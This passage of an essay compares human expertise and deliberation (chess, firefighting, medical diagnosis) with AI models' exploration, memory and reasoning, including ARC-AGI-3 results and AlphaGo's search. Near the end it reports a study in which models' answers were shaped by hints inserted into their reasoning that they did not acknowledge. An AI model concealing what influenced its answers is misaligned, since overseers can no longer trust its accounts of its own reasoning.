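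McCoy and colleagues turned this format into a test for language models in 2025. PCMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* describes 750 questions from ten datasets, nine of them newly released. Pittman's *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician* reports that the models did better than medical students but worse than residents (doctors in specialist training) and attending physicians (fully qualified doctors). In ICT&health's *Study*, McCoy says this is because advanced models often misjudge uncertainty, give too much weight to trivial details, and fail to change their conclusions when information about the patient changes. Some of the tuning meant to make models more helpful had made them more overconfident.

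In *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, an earlier version of the study, the reasoning model o1-preview scored below GPT-4o, although it did better on other medical tests. Perhaps training on problems with one right answer encourages a model to treat every new fact as decisive, but a single comparison isn't enough to establish that.

Agreement with a panel is also an imperfect standard, because doctors can share a mistake and a model that avoided it would score lower. The clinicians in Meehl's review were experts too, and simple formulas predicted better than they did. Still, a model that does not change its estimate when given a relevant fact is flawed by any standard. Both o1-preview and GPT-4o date from 2024, and it remains unclear whether the models of late 2026 have closed this gap.

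Other medical results from the same period fit this picture. In 2025, *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* found that models including o1 were overconfident on unusual clinical problems, like the chess players who were sure the smothered mate was the fastest win. In a 2026 study publicised by Mass General Brigham, Rao and colleagues tested 21 models and found them weak at the open-ended start of a case, when a doctor has to work out the possibilities. The newest models they tested were of the GPT-5 generation, which later models have replaced.

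### Games without instructions

Exploration is easier to test than surprise because researchers can count what a player does. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small computer games. Players get a list of the available buttons but no explanation of what the buttons do, what the rules are or how to win.

A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last move, or select a cell. After each action, the player sees what has changed. Nothing moves until the player acts, so fast reactions don't help. The designers left out words, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". They relied on ideas they expected any person to have, such as that objects persist, that a shape has an inside and an outside, and that some things pursue goals.

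The first level of each game is easy and serves as a silent tutorial. Later levels combine what the player has learned with new mechanics. To keep the games different, the designers asked whether one program could solve two of them while being at least 50 percent shorter than two separate programs. If it could, the games were probably too similar. They also ran automated players that pressed buttons at random for up to a million steps, to make sure nobody could get past the tutorial by luck.

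The *ARC-AGI-3* report divides the task into exploring, building a model of how the game works, setting a goal, and planning. Setting a goal here means discovering what the designers have already decided counts as winning. Despite the similar name, this differs from Schön's problem setting, in which Petra had to decide for herself that six separate classrooms were too small in scale.

### Scoring against people

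Finishing a level earns little credit if it takes far more actions than a person needs. For each completed level, the score is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

where h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the AI system took. This is the version in the official scoring program, as *VISTA* (2026), a paper on a system for playing the games, gives it. If people need 10 actions and the AI system takes 20, it gets 25 percent, and if it takes 100, it would get 1 percent. In practice the foundation stops a run after five times the human number. The upper limit of 1.15 lets a very efficient level make up for a slightly poor one, but no level can outweigh the rest.

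Later levels count for more of the score. In a game with five levels, the first contributes one fifteenth and the last five fifteenths, so a system that finishes only the first four can get at most ten fifteenths, however efficiently it plays. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that only actions in the game are counted, so a model can deliberate for any length of time before each one without lowering its score.

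When the foundation states that people can solve 100 percent of the games, it means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished every level. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for 342 plays of the 25 public games. Adding up its table shows that players solved the whole game in 145 of them, or 42 percent. All ten players solved the game "r11l", but only two of 14 solved "bp35".

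The baseline h is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, so people who got stuck do not affect it. An AI system therefore has to do considerably better than a typical member of the public to score 100 percent. The players had one attempt at each game, usually about 20 minutes at most, and nothing to write on. They received about $130 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they solved.

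### From under one percent to one hundred

When the benchmark came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any general-purpose model, at 0.5 percent. A simpler program had scored 12.58 percent on three hidden games in a trial competition in 2025. It tried a great many actions, using a small neural network to predict which ones would change the screen. The language models were expected to understand the games, and that spring the foundation's staff reviewed 160 replays of two newer models to find out why they didn't.

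ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that models most often saw what an action did but not how to use it to solve the game. In one game, Opus 4.7 learned by the fourth step that one button rotated a container, and saw by the sixth that another poured paint. But it never concluded that it should turn the container to the correct side and then pour to copy the pattern on display.

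Models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 treated a game about matching keys as the arcade game Breakout and wasted actions testing moves that would have made sense there. These models had never practised the game, unlike Schön's specialists who "overlearn" familiar cases, but they had learned about so many other games that a superficial resemblance misled them.

In a third kind of failure, success hid a mistake. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that clicking teleported its character. The second level required it to push shapes into matching places, but it kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. The children with the weighted blocks saw the block fall, whereas Opus had no reason to question its theory because it had won the first level.

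The two models tended to go wrong in opposite ways. Opus 4.7 settled early on a theory and acted on it even when it was false, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea and then went on considering others. Quist told Petra to impose a layout and be ready to break it up later. This requires committing to a frame without getting stuck in it, which neither model managed.

By the autumn, the strongest models had overcome these failures. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the scores up to 20 November 2026, and the table below gives a selection.

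| Model | Date in 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 September | 99.95% |
| Grok 4.7 | 21 September | 10.05% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 October | 2.82% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October | 97.46% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 5 November | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10 November | 99.09% |
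| GPT-6.2 | 17 November | 100.00% |

The list omits the test conditions, which greatly affect the scores. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored at most 62.7 percent under the standard conditions and 99.9 percent when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the jump from 7.78 percent to 99.95 therefore overstates how much the models themselves improved over the summer. But 62.7 percent is about eight times the earlier score under the same conditions.

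At its highest reasoning setting and with its earlier reasoning available, Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model has learned how a game works, it plays about as efficiently as a person, although the foundation had expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people even when they succeeded. But Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted.

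On this benchmark, the leading models have closed the gap in exploration that was wide in March. Several smaller and cheaper models still perform about as well as all the models did in the spring. An employer using one of them could not assume that it would cope with an unfamiliar system just because GPT-6.2 would.

### What the scores say about Schön's list

Astra's results count against Schön's doubts about figures. Before it could reason about a game, it had to identify objects in a grid of coloured cells. One of its notes reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", so it had already picked out a player, a position, a direction, and whether the player was carrying anything. Researchers disagree about how much of the difficulty came from this step. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* is subtitled "Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3". The foundation thought perception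 was not the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game when researchers gave it a suitable strategy but did not change how it saw the screen.

Astra also went through a cycle of seeing, acting and seeing again, and it had to use effects it had not expected. Its worlds were prestructured and constant, as Schön's prediction requires. But the program had to work out for itself their elements and rules, which Schön had expected a person to supply.

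The games do not test how a player appreciates quality or how its intentions evolve, because a level is either finished or not and its goal never changes. ARC Prize says the games are closed-ended, unlike the real world, and does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence.

The games may also have been less unfamiliar to the models by September. The scores come from private games that the foundation deliberately made different from the public ones. But a company could still generate thousands of similar games and train a model on them, as the foundation warned at the launch. The foundation believed something like this had happened, perhaps by accident, with its earlier puzzles, because Google's Gemini 3 had used their colour code in its reasoning without being told it. The foundation's account of Astra does not discuss the possibility of such training. If models did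 train this way, they learned a general approach to games without instructions, which is useful but less impressive than working out such a game for the first time.

Good scores don't show how a system reached them. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) notes that a model can match people's efficiency without having formed the same abstractions or revised the same hypotheses. In Schön's terms, the leading models have achieved functional equivalence at these games, but this doesn't establish phenomenological equivalence.

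### Keeping the lesson

A language model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it. Whatever it learns about a new situation has to fit into its context, the text and images available to it when it produces its next words. A model that reads three examples of an unusual way to format dates can then format a fourth correctly without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning. What the model learns this way lasts only as long as the examples, or a record of them, remain in the context.

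Long tasks make this kind of learning harder. Each screen in ARC-AGI-3 has 4,096 cells, so a complete record of a game soon fills the model's context. The software around the model, called a harness, has to select what to keep. In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes in its replies. The Decoder explains that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in this harness because its reasoning was discarded after each action. OpenAI ran the model again with software that kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of cutting it off, and reported a better score than Claude Opus 5's.

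The same change took Astra from 62.7 to 99.9 percent. Astra scored 96.7 percent even with its reasoning setting at "none", as long as it could keep its previous work. TNW contrasts this with its lower score at full effort under the standard conditions. On these games, keeping previous work helped Astra more than reasoning harder did. On the games it solved both with and without that work, Astra finished more than three times as fast with it and used about half as much text.

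The difference between the two scores also shows that writing good notes is a separate skill. Astra invented a compact notation for each game to record where objects were, which controls moved them, and what it still planned to do. Its notes were more precise than other models', but they evidently left out something that was in its full reasoning. Schön would have expected this, because people also know more than they write down.

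### Memory in files and programs

Some agents keep their notes outside the context, in files they can search. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, gave Claude Opus 5 a text file with the current screen and a log of every earlier one. The model could search the log and write small programs to analyse it. Strands reports that Opus 5 solved all the levels this way without seeing any images. Opus 5's official score was 30 percent, though the two results may not come from the same set of games.

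Astra went further in a harness that let it run its own code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote programs to find routes, then to handle combat, and then to predict how the patrols would move. It also wrote one that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. This program serves the same purpose as surprise in Schön's account, because it reveals a wrong theory as soon as a prediction fails. Such a check could have helped Opus 4.7 when it won a level for the wrong reason.

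Memory systems that people design do not always suit a new task. Researchers at Duke University built one for Opus 4.6 while looking at three of the public games. The model used it to score the 97.1 percent on a version of one further game, but on another it scored zero with or without the system. The foundation concluded that such systems contain some of their designers' understanding of particular games. A model that decides for itself what to record, as Astra did, avoids that problem.

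The newest models now usually learn from the levels they solve within a game. However, a model starts the next game without what it learned unless someone has saved its notes.

### Learning that changes the weights

Notes differ from skill as the Dreyfuses described it, because a skilled person no longer depends on maxims. Conway-Smith gives a related account in which practice turns explicit strategies into fast, automatic routines. An agent that consults its notes is still like a learner who looks up the maxim every time. The lesson becomes part of how the model responds only if training changes its weights.

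Continual learning means repeatedly training a model on new experience without damaging what it already knows. Singh and colleagues found that their models improved on the tasks they were practising but rapidly got worse at others. Engineers can limit this damage by mixing old material into the new training, or by leaving the original weights alone and training a small set of additional ones. Both approaches require someone to decide which experiences the model should permanently learn from, because some teach false lessons. For example, an agent that learned from Opus 4.7's first level would have wrongly concluded that clicking causes teleportation.

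A more limited method, test-time training, adjusts a model's weights on the examples in the problem it is about to solve. It produced the breakthrough in the foundation's 2024 competition, a score of 53.5 percent on the first set of ARC puzzles. The next year, a team from Nvidia used it in a small model that won with 24 percent on a harder set. GPT-6.2 has since scored 98.5 and 95.8 percent on the two sets. Leading models now do well on such puzzles mainly by reasoning at length, which shows that a model can also adapt to a new puzzle without changing its weights.

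Learning from earlier cases may matter more for work that lasts for years. The ARC games are intentionally unlike one another, so they can't show whether an agent that has finished fifty of them does any better on the next. The neonatal nurses learned to recognise infections by seeing many babies, most of whom probably differed only slightly from the one before. An agent could keep notes on every patient it had helped with, but the 2026 results don't show whether reading those notes would be as good as the nurses' practice. The notes would have the clear advantage that other agents could use a copy immediately, without a training course, though the copy would include any mistakes.

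## Deliberative rationality: how experts check an intuition

Saved notes and further training can improve an AI agent's response to the next case, but they don't show whether the response it has just produced is good. The Dreyfuses thought human experts can examine an intuitive response before acting on it. They called this deliberative rationality, discussed it for about fifteen pages in *Mind Over Machine*, and said experts do it "when time permits and outcomes are crucial". Rousse and Dreyfus later renamed it "perspectival deliberation", which is clearer because the expert is examining an intuitive perspective.

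Sometimes more than one perspective comes to mind and the expert has to choose. A chess player might see a position both as a chance to attack the king and as a chance to trade pieces and win slowly. The player imagines the positions each plan would lead to and compares them, allowing for risk, urgency and confidence. If there is time, the player may also ask someone more experienced. The comparison still relies on intuition, because the player has to sense whether each imagined position is good or bad.

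At other times only one perspective comes to mind, but with a feeling of unease. Rousse and Dreyfus trace this feeling to earlier cases in which a detail that seemed unimportant turned out to matter. The expert can delay acting and concentrate on such details, and the situation may then look different. A chess player who studies pieces that have no part in the current plan may discover what the opponent is planning. The Dreyfuses thought this helped protect against tunnel vision, their term for missing a new perspective that would explain recent events better.

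People use calculative deliberation when they have no perspective on a situation. They face a collection of facts, any of which might matter, and work out what to do from rules and maxims. Beginners have no alternative. According to Rousse and Dreyfus, experts who deliberate this way usually perform worse for a while, although the effort may lead to a new intuition.

| Situation | What the expert has to go on | What the expert does |
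|---|---|---|
| Things go as expected | An intuition that fits | Acts on it |
| Things change in a familiar way | Another perspective, learned earlier, that takes over | Acts differently without deliberating |
| Several perspectives come to mind | Competing intuitions | Imagines where each would lead |
| Something seems slightly wrong | An intuition and some unease | Attends to details that seemed unimportant |
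| The situation is truly unfamiliar | No perspective, or one that has failed | Reasons from rules and maxims, or deliberately picks a perspective |

### Why new situations send experts back to rules

The last row matters for the claim that new problems will be left to people. In the Dreyfus model, intuition comes from experience, so an expert without relevant experience has no relevant intuition. Rousse and Dreyfus give the example of someone who keeps tripping over roots in an unfamiliar park and adopts a maxim to lift their feet higher. That person has been an expert walker for decades but is now following a rule, much as a beginner would.

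Deliberative rationality needs an intuition to work on, so it cannot fill the gap when an expert has none. It applies in partly familiar situations, where the expert has a sense of what is going on but some reason to doubt it. In a truly new situation, according to the Dreyfus model, experts apply rules, as the Dreyfuses thought computers always did. An expert may still do this better than a beginner, with more rules to choose from and more knowledge of related cases. But the model gives no reason to expect a person to do it better than a machine, so anyone who wants to reserve new problems for people needs a different argument.

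The line between partly familiar and truly new situations is also hard to draw. Rousse and Dreyfus draw it by whether a perspective occurs to the expert, which an observer cannot see and may not be able to predict. They are not entirely consistent, since they describe choosing between several intuitive perspectives as perspectival deliberation but, a few pages earlier, list it among the circumstances in which experts may fall back on calculation. To test the theory, researchers would need to measure how familiar a situation is before seeing how the expert handles it.

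### The fire at Mann Gulch

Rousse and Dreyfus's most dramatic example is the Mann Gulch fire in Montana, which killed thirteen people in August 1949. A crew of smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute into remote country, had gone to fight what looked like a small fire. Suddenly it was 200 yards away and coming towards them with flames 30 feet high. The foreman, Wagner Dodge, turned the crew round and headed for the ridge, where there was less to burn. But the way up led through grass two and a half feet tall, and the fire kept gaining on them.

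Dodge told the crew to drop their tools. Then he lit a fire in the grass around them and ordered everyone to lie down where it had burned. They thought he had "gone nuts", and nobody obeyed. Dodge lay in the ashes, where the heat was less intense, and lived. Only two of the other fifteen survived.

According to Rousse and Dreyfus, Dodge at first saw the grass as something to push through on the way to the ridge, but sensed vaguely that it might matter. When he lost confidence in reaching the ridge, he focused on the grass and now saw it as something he could burn to make a refuge. They say this is plausibly a case of perspectival deliberation.

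The Dreyfuses' explanation is weak because it depends on Dodge having a vague sense that the grass mattered, and they say only that he "presumably" had it. They took the story from an article by the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who had drawn on Norman Maclean's 1992 book about the fire. Dodge could instead have reasoned that fire needs fuel and that burnt ground has none, which would be calculative deliberation. In Maclean's account, Dodge told the official inquiry that lighting the fire had seemed the logical thing to do. That sounds more like reasoning than a sudden change in how things looked, though the Dreyfuses would reply that experts' explanations of their own actions are unreliable.

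Dodge's case is harder to classify under the definitions given by Rousse and Dreyfus. They say experts turn to calculation when events undermine the perspective they were acting on, and the approaching fire had undermined Dodge's. They also say perspectival deliberation happens when time allows, and Dodge had hardly any time.

The case shows that a person in extreme danger can very quickly find a new plan that works. It answers Eraut's doubts about reflection under time pressure better than any of Schön's own cases. But only one person in sixteen found the plan, and the two other survivors escaped by reaching the ridge, as Dodge had first intended. The case cannot show how Dodge thought of his plan, or how often an experienced foreman's sudden change of plan gets people killed.

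### The argument between Gobet and the Dreyfuses

In *The Future of Expertise*, Gobet wrote that according to the Dreyfuses, experts "do not carry out search nor use analytical thinking". He added that they had ignored the evidence from de Groot, whose chess players thought aloud and clearly searched. In *Commentary on Fernand Gobet’s (2018) “The Future of Expertise”*, Stuart Dreyfus and Rousse called this "a complete caricature".

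They said Gobet had overlooked the opening words of the Dreyfuses' sentence about experts not solving problems, "When things are proceeding normally". They also pointed to the book's section on deliberative rationality, which describes a chess master examining sequences of moves and judging the resulting positions by intuition. Stuart Dreyfus had discussed de Groot's work approvingly in a 1982 paper.

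In *Reply to Dreyfus and Rousse (2018)*, Gobet (2018) quoted other passages from the same book. The Dreyfuses wrote there that an expert's deliberation "does not require calculative problem solving" and that "experts act arationally", meaning without consciously taking a situation apart and putting it back together. They also wrote that consciously calculating returns people to the level of a novice or, at best, a competent performer. Gobet concluded that the Dreyfuses claimed both that experts calculate when things are not normal and that they don't, without ever explaining when each applies. He also argued that at least one of de Groot's positions was perfectly normal, and that players searched there too. He thought it was worse that the book left out de Groot's results because the 1982 paper showed that the Dreyfuses knew about them.

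Dreyfus and Rousse were right that Gobet's summary was wrong, because the Dreyfuses' book describes a master working through sequences of moves and so doesn't claim that experts never search. Gobet also went too far in accusing the Dreyfuses of contradiction. They could consistently say that experts calculate but use intuition to choose which moves to examine and to judge the results, whereas beginners calculate without that guidance. But the book doesn't draw this distinction clearly, and the 2021 chapter still blurs it.

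Gobet's stronger point is about normal positions. If masters search even in these, the sentence Dreyfus and Rousse relied on is false for chess, at least when players have plenty of time. The Dreyfuses could reply that players asked to choose a move and talk about it will deliberate more than they would in a game. That is a fair worry about the method, but it needs evidence.

Tsai (2022), in *Beyond intuitive know-how*, describes another reply the Dreyfuses could make. They place deliberation either below expertise, as calculation, or above it, as something that leads towards mastery. When a critic points to an expert who deliberates, they can say that this person was performing at a different level at that moment. No counterexample could then refute their claim about experts, because it would be true by definition.

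The philosopher Barbara Montero, another critic, holds that experts often perform best while planning and monitoring what they do. Byrd asks in *The Roles of Intuition & Reflection in Skill & Expertise* whether Montero and the Dreyfuses disagree, since both accept that experts sometimes reflect and neither says they must. They do disagree about how much reflection helps. Tsai quotes Montero's complaint that, on Dreyfus's view, slow thinking reassures chess players about their first choice but "rarely leads to better moves". The Dreyfuses' *Mind Over Machine* says similarly that "quality of move choice depends surprisingly little on anything beyond pure intuitive response". Researchers can test this claim by varying players' thinking time.

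### Chess against the clock

The Dreyfuses' own evidence came from fast chess games that Julio Kaplan played against a master while adding up numbers. But nobody measured how much better Kaplan would have played with normal time limits and without the addition task.

Gobet and Simon studied Garry Kasparov's chess matches against national teams. Kasparov played four to eight opponents at once, so he had much less time than usual for each move. Gobet reports in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* that Kasparov's median result was 2,682 on the Elo scale, still the standard of a world-class grandmaster. Gobet and Simon concluded that recognising patterns matters more than looking ahead.

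Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst disagreed, and in 2003 they compared games between the same top grandmasters at about three minutes a move and at less than thirty seconds a move. They used a computer to find blunders, which they generally defined as moves at least a pawn and a half worse than the program's choice. The players made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in the slow games and 6.85 in the fast ones. When they played fast without seeing the board, they made 7.63, which was not reliably different from 6.85.

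Chabris and Hearst called the difference in blunders between slow and fast games substantial. Gobet replied that players in the fast games had less than a sixth of the time but made only 36.5 percent more blunders, far fewer than he would expect if looking ahead were the key to skill. Both descriptions are reasonable. Over 40 moves, a player would blunder about once in five slow games and about once in every three or four fast ones, which could matter a good deal in a tournament. The count also leaves out small mistakes, which Gobet thinks lose more top-level games than blunders do.

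Gobet emphasizes recognition, so his view is closer to the Dreyfuses' than his later quarrel with them suggests. Still, in *Concepts without intuition lose the game* (2011), he rejected both Hubert Dreyfus's view and the opposing one as too extreme.

Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, studied blitz tournaments, where each player has five minutes for the whole game. Blitz results accounted for up to 81 percent of the variance in players' overall ratings, although players had less than 5 percent of the usual time. This figure describes how players compare with one another, so it could stay the same even if everyone played much worse in blitz, because the strongest would still beat the weakest. *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016) raises another problem in its title. If players still look ahead in fast games, good blitz results do not come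 from intuition alone.

*Intuition in chess* (Chassy, Lahaye and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2012 experiment in which Moxley and colleagues asked players for a first move and then let them think, allowing five minutes for each position. In complex positions, players at every level tended to improve on their first idea. The quality of the first move accounted for 7.8 percent of the variance in skill, and that of the final move for 15.2 percent. Final moves therefore reflected players' strength better than first moves did, which suggests that strong players also deliberate better. Chassy and colleagues object that both figures are low, and that the first move was not a snap judgement because players usually study a position for a couple of minutes before they suggest anything.

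Chassy and colleagues allowed much less time in their own experiment, showing 63 players, including eight rated above 2,700, positions for five seconds each and asking who was winning and by how much. Skill accounted for 44 percent of the variance in the size of the errors, so a strong player's first impression is evidently valuable. But players did worse when there were more pieces on the board. The researchers argue that this fits chunks and templates better than the Dreyfuses' idea of an unanalysable whole, which gives no reason to expect a difference.

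The newest experiment suggests that players should check a first idea before trusting it. Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, gave 92 German club and tournament players 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to suggest others and four minutes to decide. The players kept their first move in only 37.3 percent of cases. Experts' average rating of the moves rose from 2.32 for the first choice to 2.93 for the final one, and the rise was larger in tactical positions, where one precise move can decide the game. Raab and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the quick choices were no worse than the considered ones. In the smaller study that this one followed up, time pressure made no difference to the quality of the strongest players' moves.

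These results support the Dreyfuses on how much a strong player sees at once. They were less right about the deliberation that follows, because thinking longer improves moves, especially in complicated positions. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) found that players of another board game plan further ahead as they become more expert, which suggests that planning helps them.

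### What a minute's thought is worth

If thinking sometimes helps and always takes time, a player has to decide when to do it. Researchers in AI worked out a way to describe this decision in the early 1990s:

value of thinking = E[max U] − max E[U] − c

U is how good an option really is, for example the chance of winning after a particular move, and E is the average over everything the player thinks possible. The first term is what the player can expect after finding out how good each option is and taking the best. The second is what the player can expect from choosing now. The last, c, is what the player loses by using the time to think.

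Suppose the move that looks best gives a 0.60 chance of winning. A riskier rival has a 0.25 chance of being a strong move, which would give a 0.80 chance of winning, and otherwise gives 0.40, so its average is 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.50. A player who has to move now should choose the first move and expect 0.60. A player who checks the rival first will switch to it a quarter of the time and otherwise keep the first move, which gives 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.65, a gain of 0.05. If the time spent checking would lower the chance of winning by 0.02, the player should check, but a player who is short of time and would lose 0.08 should move at once.

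Checking gains the most when the moves are close in average value. If the rival move had an even chance of being worth 0.80, both moves would be worth 0.60 on average and checking would gain 0.10. Checking would gain nothing if the rival could never be worth more than 0.60, however uncertain the player felt about its value.

Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, tested whether people think longest when thinking is most useful. They used more than 12 million games from Lichess. For each position, they compared the moves Stockfish chose after a very shallow search and after a deep one. They measured the benefit of thinking as the difference between the two moves' chances of winning, as estimated by the deep search.

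In ten-minute games, players spent about 6.7 seconds longer on a move when this benefit was 0.4 than when it was zero. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds. Stronger players matched their time to the benefit modestly more closely, but even their correlations were weak, mostly between 0.1 and 0.2.

Players can't know what they will find before they look, so Russek and colleagues also calculated an expected benefit that allowed for uncertainty about each move, as in the example above. This measure predicted thinking time better. Players even thought longer over uncertain positions where the first move turned out to be best. They gained nothing from the extra thinking, but checking was still sensible given what they knew.

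The value of time is easier to measure in chess than in most work. Russek and colleagues compared how often players won from equally good positions with different amounts of time left. Each extra second reduced the chance of winning more as a player spent longer on one move, and more still when little time remained. Players' behaviour roughly fitted these effects, but they sped up less than they should have as the clock ran down. They need not have calculated the effects, since habits learned from winning and losing on time could produce the same behaviour.

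*Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) examined more than 80,000 moves from almost 1,600 professional chess games. Players took longer when a position was complex or the best move uncertain, and moved faster when they had less time left. Comparing long thinks with short ones is therefore misleading. Silicon Canals explains in a news report on chess timing research that players with more time overall chose better moves, yet the moves they spent longest on within a game tended to be worse. This is probably because they spent longest on the hardest positions.

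The formula fits deliberation in which an expert compares two perspectives better than deliberation that starts from one perspective and a feeling of unease. In the second case, the expert has not yet thought of the better option and so cannot assign it a value. At best, the expert can guess how likely it is that a better option exists. The players who were sure the smothered mate was the fastest win would have put that chance at almost zero. They would therefore have stopped thinking, which was rational by their own estimate, even though another look would have helped.

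### Second thoughts in diagnosis

Chess may also make imagining where each option leads seem more useful than it is in other fields. In the 1982 paper, Stuart Dreyfus pointed out that an imagined chess position is as complete as a real one, so a master can judge it in the same way. He warned against assuming that experts in other fields look ahead like this. A doctor cannot picture a patient's condition next week in such detail, but can go back over the evidence for a diagnosis.

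Sílvia Mamede, who studies medical education in the Netherlands, tested this with colleagues in a trial published in 2008. They asked 42 residents in internal medicine to diagnose 16 written cases, some quickly and some by a fixed procedure. For the procedure, residents wrote down their first diagnosis, then the findings that supported it, the findings that counted against it, and any expected findings that were missing. They then did the same for alternative diagnoses. Reflection made the residents more accurate on complex and unusual cases but made no difference on simple ones, as one would expect from the value of thinking.

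In 2010 the same group showed that reflection can correct a mistake caused by experience. Thirty-six residents first saw descriptions of certain diseases, and later had to quickly diagnose new patients, some of whom had similar symptoms but a different disease. The resemblance misled second-year residents more often than first-years. When the residents went back over those cases using the procedure, their accuracy improved.

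Other trials found little benefit. In a trial reported in 2014, Geoffrey Norman and colleagues studied about 200 residents, telling one group to work quickly and another to be careful, thorough and reflective. The careful group took longer, but both groups got about 45 percent of the diagnoses right. In a 2015 trial by Sandra Monteiro and colleagues, residents could go back and change their answers. They changed few, and their overall accuracy hardly rose.

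The results may differ because Mamede's procedure made residents write down what didn't fit. Someone who is only told to be careful can spend the extra time confirming a first idea, as the chess players did when they believed they were looking for alternatives. A resident who has never learned about the right disease will not find it by either method, and that may explain many of the errors in all these trials.

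The participants were trainees, so the trials do not show how much an experienced specialist would gain. Mamede's procedure fits awkwardly into the Dreyfuses' scheme. It starts from an intuition and turns attention to details that seemed unimportant, which is how Rousse and Dreyfus describe perspectival deliberation. But it consists of written steps that a beginner can follow, and the Dreyfuses regarded following such steps as a mark of the lower stages.

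## Reflection and checking in reasoning models

Mamede's residents wrote down a quick diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it. Some AI systems also start with a fast guess and test it with a slower procedure. The Go program AlphaGo is the easiest example to follow because one part of the program made the guess and another tested it.

### Search guided by a first guess

AlphaGo's policy network gave each legal move a probability, based on what strong players tend to choose. A second network, the value network, estimated who was likely to win from a given position. Before each move, the program explored thousands of possible continuations. At every position along the way, it followed the move with the highest score:

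score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

P is the policy network's probability for the move. n is the number of times the search has tried this move, and N is the number of times it has tried any move from the position. Q is the average value of the positions the move has led to, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0. The constant c sets how much the program explores.

Suppose c is 1 and N is 100. Move A has a probability of 0.6, and after 80 tries its average value is 0.50. Move B has a probability of 0.2, and after nine tries its average value is 0.48. A scores 0.50 + 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.57, while B scores 0.48 + 0.2 × 10/10, or 0.68. The program tries B next because it has tried B so few times, even though A's average value is slightly higher. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move it has tried most often.

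AlphaGo uses its first guesses about good moves to choose where to search, but the search can lead it to a different move. In the second game against Lee Sedol, it played a move that commentators at first took for a mistake. DeepMind said the program had estimated the chance of a human choosing that move at about one in 10,000. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, also learned from its own searches. Its network was trained to predict the moves those searches selected, so later searches started from better guesses.

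### Reasoning written out as text

Outside games, the options rarely come as a list of legal moves, so this kind of search is hard to apply. A reasoning model explores in the text it writes before answering. *SkillFactory* (Sprague, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a puzzle where the model must combine numbers to make 102. It adds 98, 20 and 44, gets 162, and writes that this is not 102. Then it subtracts 20 from 98 and adds 44, which makes 122, so it has to try again.

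Sprague and colleagues distinguish reflection, in which the model evaluates an answer it has reached, from retrying, in which it starts again. They point out that checking works best on problems where an answer is easier to check than to find.

Models learn these habits largely through reinforcement learning, which is training by reward. In a common version, the model answers the same question several times, and a program marks each final answer right or wrong without marking the steps that led to it. Suppose two of eight answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives about 1.7 for a right answer and −0.6 for a wrong one. Training then makes the text of the right attempts, including any reconsideration, more likely and the text of the wrong attempts less likely. The group's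 average replaces the critic in Stuart Dreyfus's account because it estimates the model's expected reward on the question.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model trained this way, R1-Zero, had started to interrupt itself. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (D'Aliberti and Ribeiro, 2026) quotes one of its phrases, "Wait... let's re-evaluate step-by-step". DeepSeek's researchers called this an "aha moment". The behavior looked much like Schön's process, with a surprise followed by a new approach.

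A model can write "wait" without reconsidering anything. Its original training text contains many examples of people changing their minds, and Sprague and colleagues cite work showing that some models already check and retry before any reinforcement learning. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) uses a list of phrases like "wait", including "hold on" and "scratch that", but warns that counting them is only a surface measure.

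One better test is to change the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted a hint into the written reasoning of three models and compared 30,000 of the resulting answers with 15,000 ordinary ones. The hint affected the answers, but the models did not mention this influence. Written reasoning can therefore influence an answer, though this doesn't show that a model's own reflection improves it. To test that, researchers compare answers before and after reflection.

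### Repairs and spoiled answers

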